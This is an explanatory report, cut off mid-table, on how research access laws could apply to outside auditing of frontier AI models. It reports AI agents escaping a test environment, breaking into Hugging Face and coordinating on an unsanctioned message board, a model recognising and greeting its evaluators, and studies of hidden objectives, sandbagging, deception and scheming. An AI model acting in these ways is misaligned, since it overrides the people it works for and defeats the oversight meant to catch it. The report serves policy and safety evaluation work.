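# What research access laws teach about opening frontier AI models to outsiders

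## What is a research access right?

A research access right is a legal rule that helps researchers study something another party owns or controls. Publishers, software makers and social media companies all hold material that outsiders want to examine. Since the late 1990s, the United States and the European Union have passed laws that limit, in quite different ways, how far those owners can keep researchers out. Outside researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have few comparable rights. The most capable AI models run on their developers' servers, so outsiders mostly need the developer's consent to test them.

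The developer therefore decides who gets access. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The developer also decides how deep the access goes and on what terms, even after something has gone wrong. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, only one outside investigation followed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes its conditions. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

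### Models, tests and depth of access

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as Gemini 4 Argon was in September 2026. Such a model consists mainly of its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and study its internals without permission. The leading American companies don't publish the weights of their best models. Customers use those models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. These models are usually called "closed-weight".

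An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might send a model several hundred requests for help in growing a dangerous pathogen and count how often it refuses. *Alignment research* studies whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and how to make it do so. For example, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the independent lab Apollo Research described a plan for six of its staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The two kinds of work overlap a good deal, because an alignment researcher who has changed how a model is trained needs an evaluation to find out whether the change worked.

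Both kinds of research depend on how much of the model the researcher can see. With *black-box access* she can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough for the pathogen test above. With *white-box access* she can also inspect the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes under this heading the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while working on an input) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper calls the middle ground *grey-box access*, where the researcher sees only a few internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each word. Most outside evaluators work with black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

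Research on lie detection illustrates the scale. Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell a language model's lies from its honest replies. They first gave the network only the text of the reply, then added the word probabilities, then the activations from inside the model, layer by layer. They ran the experiment on four models with published weights, the largest being Alibaba's Qwen 72B. An outsider could not repeat it on a closed-weight frontier model unless the developer gave her access to the model's internals.

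The difference can affect what a researcher finds. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier "auditing game" in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team with only API access did not. This was a single game, and because the successful team had both the weights and the data, it is hard to say which led to its success.

### Permissions and claims

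Lawyers use the word "right" for several relations between people. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished them early in the twentieth century. His is still by far the most widely followed account of the form rights take, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*. Two of these relations matter most for research access.

In Hohfeld's terms, a person has a *privilege*, or permission, to do something with respect to someone else when she has no duty to that person to refrain. A *claim* is a right in the strict sense, and it always comes with a duty on another person. For example, if a painter has contracted to paint a house, the owner has a claim and the painter has a duty to paint it.

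Permission to copy material for research is different from a right to be given access to it. Suppose a statute lets scholars copy books for research. A historian who photographs a rare pamphlet then infringes nobody's copyright, so the publisher cannot win damages from her. But the statute puts no duty on the library that owns the pamphlet. The librarian can close the reading room, keep the pamphlet in a safe, or show it only to readers who promise in writing not to copy it. The historian still has permission to copy, but she has no legal complaint if the library keeps her from using that permission. If the statute obliged the library to produce any pamphlet a scholar asked for, she would have a claim, and a librarian who turned her away would be breaking the law.

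A claim to see the pamphlet and permission to copy it are separate, and neither includes the other. A historian with only the claim could read the pamphlet at the desk and still infringe copyright by photographing it. A researcher who wants to run software over ten thousand pamphlets needs both the claim and the permission.

Some philosophers doubt that a bare permission is a right at all, since it leaves everyone else free to interfere. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that other laws generally protect the permission. Nobody has a specific claim to walk down a public street, but anyone who wanted to stop a pedestrian would probably have to assault or harass her, which the law forbids. This reply works much less well for someone testing an AI model, because the developer can stop her by closing her account on its own servers, usually without breaking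 any law.

Hohfeld's two remaining relations are powers and immunities. A *power* is the ability to change legal positions. For example, a company that can rewrite its terms of service has a power over its users. An *immunity* is protection against someone else's power. One immunity is especially important in research law. If a statute permits copying for research and makes any contract term to the contrary unenforceable, a publisher can still put a clause forbidding it in the contract, but the clause no longer removes the permission. Lawyers call this a contract override.

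### Four barriers

Researchers can be obstructed by law, contract terms, technical blocks or simple refusal. Permissions deal well with legal obstacles and partly with contract terms and technical blocks, but they don't help when someone simply refuses access.

Law is a barrier when the research itself is unlawful. Copying articles to analyse them may infringe copyright, and breaking the encryption on software may violate a ban on circumvention. In these cases, a legal permission is enough to remove the barrier because it removes the liability. It also helps researchers who would never have been taken to court, since those who are unsure of their legal position tend to drop or narrow their projects.

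AI companies have relied heavily on contract terms to restrict outside research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service at that time prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive model flaws. Breaking the usage policy also broke the terms of service, which allowed the company to close the user's account or sue. Some researchers had already lost their accounts while doing good-faith work, without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that frontier models gave companies more leverage than earlier technology had. People can use a search engine without an account and can read many social media posts in public, but the prominent AI models required an account, and only the user saw the output.

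A permission removes this barrier only if it comes with a contract override, because a researcher can otherwise sign away a legal permission by accepting the terms of service. A company can also lower the barrier by offering a *safe harbor*, a promise not to punish research done in good faith under stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension. A binding promise gives the researcher a limited claim, since the company has a duty not to punish her research but no duty to show her anything.

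Whether permission to break a digital lock is enough depends on where the lock is. A security researcher who buys a car or a medical device may need only that permission, because she can do the rest herself. A frontier model's weights are on somebody else's computers. To reach them uninvited, she would have to break in, and an exception in copyright law is no defence to computer crime. Milder blocks also hinder research. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators cannot reliably test a model through its commercial version alone, because guardrails may hide its capabilities and request limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. The developer can lift such limits quickly, but to require this, a law has to put a duty on the developer, which means giving someone a claim.

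A company can refuse access without a technical barrier or a contract clause. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers without connections at a company might never hear back about their applications for access, and that the companies had no obligation to answer. Companies can also choose whether to give government bodies access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models. On 1 December the institute published results for two OpenAI models, so OpenAI had either restored access or never fully withdrawn it.

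Only a claim removes this barrier. Claims can come from contracts as well as statutes, but a company must first agree to a contract and has a large say in what it covers. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI ran into difficulty within three weeks of its announcement. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI's head of research called a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, Apollo is entitled only to what OpenAI agreed to give.

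A claim is also weaker when lawmakers leave the duty behind it vague, as they sometimes do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but it does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely for that reason.

### The three laws

*Copyright exceptions for research* exist in many countries and differ widely. The EU's main exception comes from a 2019 directive that requires member states to let research organisations copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text, images or data. It permits copying only of works to which the researchers already have lawful access, but contract terms cannot take away this permission.

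The *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (DMCA) is a 1998 United States statute. Section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can waive this ban for particular uses for three years at a time, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024). The Librarian issued the current waivers in October 2024, including one for security researchers.

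Article 40 of the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), an EU regulation of 2022, gives qualifying researchers a legal claim to data for studying systemic risks, the kinds of large-scale harm that the act lists. The claim applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Before the DSA, such research depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that the platforms do not publish. Article 40 will begin to apply to ChatGPT in January 2027.

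## What access do alignment and evaluation researchers need?

The access researchers need depends on what they are trying to find out. They can learn whether a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock by asking it. Asking will tell them little about whether training rewarded the chatbot for deceiving its developers, and they may need records that never leave the company. The table gives one example for each kind of access.

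| What the researcher gets | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | How often does the model refuse to help with a dangerous pathogen? |
| Word probabilities | How likely is a harmful reply that is too rare to turn up in a few hundred samples? |
| Activations | Do the model's internal states differ when it lies? |
| Weights and fine-tuning | Does safety training merely hide a dangerous ability? |
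| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Did a bad tendency appear in training and then drop out of sight? |
| Training data | What taught the model this behaviour? |
| Usage logs | Has the model tried to get round its controls while working inside the company? |
| Internal documents and staff | Does anyone act when a monitor raises an alarm? |

Charnock and colleagues define even black-box access, the first row, to include several things that ordinary customers rarely get. Evaluators would see the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it replies. They could also use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switch off the safety classifiers, which are separate filters that screen requests and replies. This access helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed a question about pathogens because it didn't know the answer or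 because its safeguards prevented it from answering.

Researchers also need background information and time. A company's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before a conversation starts, can make a model look incapable when it is only following those instructions. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week at most in 2025. Evaluators with less than three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

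### The 2024 argument about black-box audits

At the start of 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models relied on black-box access, with a little documentation at best. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they easily miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). They also can't study the model apart from its filters. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

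Auditors with access to a model's internals have better tools. They can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search systematically for harmful inputs. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that it normally doesn't show. None of this requires them to have their own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to make that copy.

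But papers define these terms differently. Casper and colleagues treat all fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on a researcher's own data under grey-box access. A rule that promised only "grey-box access" would lead to disputes about whether it included fine-tuning.

Industry had taken the opposite view. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur made an academic case for black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They argued that it is the least an auditor needs, and that it works on any kind of model, shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They left open when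 an auditor needs more.

### Access, data and compute

Cen later took up that question with two other researchers. Goyal and colleagues, whose lie-detection experiment came up earlier, ran three audit tasks, each with a small neural network called a *probe* that served as the auditor. They varied three resources together: access (how far into the model the probe could read), data (how many queries it could use) and compute (how many adjustable parameters it had). They trained the probe 64 times at every combination, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

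The first task was to estimate unfairness. If *f(x)* is a model's prediction for person *x*, and *A* marks which of two groups the person belongs to, the fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions:

Δ = | E[ *f(x)* | *A* = 1 ] − E[ *f(x)* | *A* = 0 ] |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and used the probe to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the classifiers' hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. This is expected because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to average.

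The results for manipulation detection were quite different. In this kind of manipulation, a dishonest developer receives a query but reports the model's response to a different, plausible-looking input that flips the prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

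Given only predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no doesn't show what input produced it. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06 more, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model. In this setting, then, an auditor who suspects a company of doctoring its answers can't make up for missing access by asking more questions. The classifiers in both tasks were tiny, with five input features each, and frontier models may behave differently.

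In the lie-detection task, system prompts told real language models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive got wrong a statement that it otherwise got right. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

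For this task, a developer could help researchers a great deal without revealing much about its model. The researchers averaged the layer's activations over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers before giving them to the probe. A developer could in principle send those numbers through an API without sharing its weights. This would still carry some risk, since Charnock and colleagues warn that even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

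The results behind these averages differ greatly between models. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. On Mistral's model, adding deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra data could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on one model could easily be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user's harmful request pressured a model into choosing a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes scored 0.49 there on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More data usually made performance on new lies worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise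 when a model had been instructed to lie. This is a serious limitation for alignment research, which is most concerned with lies that models tell without being instructed to.

Even a detector that scores 0.99 can raise mostly false alarms if lies are rare. It might catch 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, it would raise more than 50 false alarms for every lie it caught. Better methods may exist, and Goyal and colleagues present their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could do with the same resources. But even an auditor with full access needs a method that works on the problem at hand.

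### The search for a hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training data. The best-known evidence on such access comes from the auditing game mentioned earlier, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes its design. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies, and reward models have known biases. A "red team" trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting those biases, then trained it not to reveal that objective. "Blue teams", who did not know the objective, had to find it using behavioural tests, tools for interpreting the model's internals and analysis of the training data.

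Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the one with only API access, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later study of auditing techniques. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes the successes largely to access to samples of the training data, though a single game can't separate the effect of the samples from the effect of access to the weights. *AuditBench* also cites a second game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on tests.

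In the first game, the red team planted the objective deliberately, so the data contained evidence of it. An objective that nobody planted might leave fainter traces. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes between tendencies caused by one broken dataset and those caused by diffuse pressure across hundreds of training environments. In the second case, an auditor could read any single sample and see nothing wrong.

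### Testing only the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, September 2026) argues that testing only that checkpoint misses some of the most serious risks. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model might start an unauthorised deployment inside the company or tamper with its successor. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in July, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. The Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests on a final checkpoint could not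 have caught it.

Apollo's remaining reason for giving outsiders white-box access is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. When Apollo Research assessed Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But it also mentioned much more often that it might be under evaluation, and at one point in its chain of thought it greeted the evaluators who would read it. Apollo was therefore less confident in the good result. Apollo Research (2026) had already made this argument for white-box access in May.

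The July paper on training runs makes a more speculative argument about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. Earlier in training, it might still make mistakes or reason openly, and an evaluator with intermediate checkpoints could then catch signs of scheming that the final model no longer shows.

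Apollo says it is very uncertain about this. Nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge outside experiments, and one might stay hidden throughout training, in which case the checkpoints wouldn't help. Apollo also hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the answer. The argument from internal use is stronger because it doesn't depend on scheming and has a real example in the Hugging Face incident.

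Checkpoints alone would not answer some important questions. A model might behave deceptively in an evaluator's test, but it is much more worrying if it also did so during training and was rewarded for it. To find out, the evaluator has to see the training data, including records of what the model did and how the developer's system scored it. She may also need to know why the developer intervened in training. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on reasoning that looks better. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model has in effect learned to write reassuring reasoning, and its chain of thought is no longer good evidence of how it actually reasons. Apollo proposes that developers log such decisions and share the log with reviewers, possibly with redactions.

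Checkpoint tests are the easiest of these to arrange. A developer can run an outsider's tests on its own machines and send back the results, although an evaluator who can query the checkpoints directly can follow up on unexpected results. The tests can run alongside training, so Apollo does not expect them to delay a release.

Researchers need usage logs and access to staff to find out what models have actually done inside a company. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to claim, among other things, that its models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Laboratory tests can't establish that, and it is one of the areas Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is meant to examine. The evaluation organisation METR faced a similar question when it led the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.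 Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents had coordinated for several days on an unsanctioned message board.

Reading such records takes a lot of work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that the incident was so large that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They recommend that evaluators inside a company get the same access as employees who do similar work, including interviews and internal messaging. Logs may show that a monitor flagged something, but an outsider will often have to ask the staff what happened next.

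### Can open-weight models stand in?

For many purposes, researchers don't need access to closed models, because they can download capable models whose weights are public. They can inspect and fine-tune such a model without anyone's permission, and other researchers can repeat the work on the same weights. Casper and colleagues note that most academic evaluation work has historically used models with openly available parameters, data and methods. For developing new methods, open-weight models may well be better than closed ones. *AuditBench*, for example, tests auditing tools on models with implanted behaviours, so the researchers know the right answer in advance.

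Researchers can't safely assume that a finding about Gemma or Mistral holds for an unreleased model from OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues got noticeably different results from four open-weight models on the same task, and whether a closed model has a hidden objective depends on its own training. Published weights may also come without the checkpoints and training data that Apollo wants to examine, and researchers can't learn from them how a different company uses its models internally.

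Outside researchers can't use open-weight models to test how well a closed model's deployed safeguards work, because its filters, system prompts and monitors run on the company's servers. They can test the whole system through the public product. But unless the company lets them test the parts separately, they can't tell whether a dangerous request got through because a filter missed it or because the model failed to refuse.

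Researchers who lack access to a closed model's gradients can partly work around this by using an open-weight model's gradients to design an attack, then trying it on the closed model by sending it queries. If the attack works, they have found a real flaw in the closed model, but if it fails, they have learned much less, because an attack built from the closed model's own gradients might have succeeded. They also still need an account with the company, on terms that allow them to attack its model.

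## What access do outsiders have to frontier models now, and who can withdraw it?

Most outsiders who study closed frontier models are paying customers. The company gives access to almost anyone who accepts its terms, and it can close an account when it decides that the user has broken them. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that those terms ruled out independent testing of most sensitive flaws. But unlike researchers with deeper access, customers haven't signed a non-disclosure agreement, so they can usually publish their results without showing them to the company first.

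Researchers have even more freedom with published weights, because a developer can't take back files that people have already downloaded. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's past assessments and describes those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 as having "no company involvement". All the listed assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, were partnerships with the developer.

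### By application or invitation

A researcher who needs more access than customers get must apply to the company or wait for an invitation. The company can ignore applications, and it chooses whom to invite. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI recruited a panel of subject-matter experts, gave them a helpful-only model and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI then reported the exercise in the system cards it publishes alongside new models.

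Some models are not available to ordinary customers. Apollo Research could assess Gemini 4 Argon in October because Google gave it access, but researchers without Google's permission could not prompt the model.

### Testing under contract

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, testers in biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safeguards, and several other organisations could read its raw chain of thought. OpenAI chooses the testers and signs a contract with each.

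Those contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, at least in the excerpts that the company released in November 2025. The confidentiality clauses covered the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement, so if OpenAI had rejected a report, the tester would have had trouble telling anyone why.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. Protecting confidential information is easy to defend when a report describes an unreleased model, but the accuracy check is harder to defend because a company and its critics can disagree about what is accurate, and here the company decides. OpenAI has still approved separate reports by several testers, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier model o1.

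Payment is a further complication. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or credit for using its models, and says payment never depends on the results. METR accepts access and free use of the models but takes no payment for its risk assessments. It can afford this policy because it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which it announced in August 2026. A smaller group might not be able to refuse payment.

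### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release by agreement with developers. The September reports about Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute showed that an agency relying on such agreements can lose its access like any other outsider.

Access can also end before outsiders have checked whether a safeguard works. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and that the launch version had blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak in its own red-teaming campaigns. But the UK institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

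### Six days inside OpenAI

To investigate the Hugging Face break-in, a METR-led team of outsiders spent six days in a company's offices examining what the company's agents had done. The team could not query the main model during that time, so it could study what the model had done but not rerun it under different conditions to find out why.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. On 28 July 2026 METR published proposals for the questions that future investigations of this kind should answer and the access they might need.

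### The September pledges

After the details of the break-in became public, the heads of several AI companies promised outsiders much more access. They called for "pacing the frontier" of AI development and proposed *embedded evaluators* as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These are outside assessors who work within an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic pledged first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside organisations.

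Companies made a separate pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge requires much less, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring one firm to run one set of tests, without letting anyone see its internal records.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR and Transluce, two organisations that stood to gain from such access. They set out five conditions:

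1. Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. No AI company should own or govern them, have other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak to its board without a filter.
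4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Three days later, Charnock and colleagues recommended in a paper that embedded assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They wanted the assessments to start with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Outsiders would then already be in place when something went wrong, which would avoid a problem that the Hugging Face investigators faced.

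OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. One was that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before publishing, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often accept a similar delay so that attackers can't exploit a bug before the patch is ready. A delay fits alignment problems less well, because if nobody knows how to fix a model that has learned to deceive its developers, it is unclear when the delay should end.

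### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce an arrangement, saying on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It gave the six team members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). On that description, the arrangement comes close to meeting the forum's fifth condition.

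METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

The two organisations had been working towards this for about a year. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In early 2026 METR received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the strength of the report's argument and the redactions in the public version, so readers could learn something about what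 had been withheld.

For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that the public version left out and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) says it tried to mark every conclusion that drew on evidence readers could not see. METR then published two versions of the review, one assessing the report as first received and the other taking account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommended the first, which let readers see its opinion of the original report.

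METR has sometimes reached conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, METR guessed that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also told readers that examples missing from the public version, which they couldn't examine, had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

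Redaction caused a bigger problem the following month. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, because publishing a faster way to build powerful AI might make everyone less safe. But other researchers now can't check one of the year's most important findings and have to rely on METR's judgement.

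### The dismissals at OpenAI

While Anthropic was preparing to admit METR, OpenAI was in a dispute over what its staff could tell outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

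The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Korbak and colleagues argued that close communication with outside investigators had been essential to building trust, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the company's policies at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account that she had been given access to for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

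OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said the dismissals followed an investigation and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Both accounts may be sincere. If the rules were changing during the investigation, an employee could believe a disclosure was part of his job while the company believed it was a leak.

The three former employees said that the dismissals had made their colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR the following month, but the terms described below still give some reason to worry about restrictions on auditors.

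In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) took the dismissals as evidence against self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral. But the dismissals do expose a gap in the forum's five conditions, which protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who talk to them. Even if an evaluator has a right to ask an engineer whether anyone acts on a monitor's alarms, the engineer can withhold a useful answer if he thinks he could be fired for giving one.

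### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups have quite different jobs.

Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can sample checkpoints and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline that METR will assess OpenAI's monitors. Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

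Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's. It will study the internals of models to help monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but such work serves OpenAI as much as it checks the company.

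The table compares the Hugging Face investigation with the three embedded arrangements whose terms are best known.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they can examine | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Three researchers, six days | Seven agreed questions, with no queries to the main model | Could redact any non-public information |
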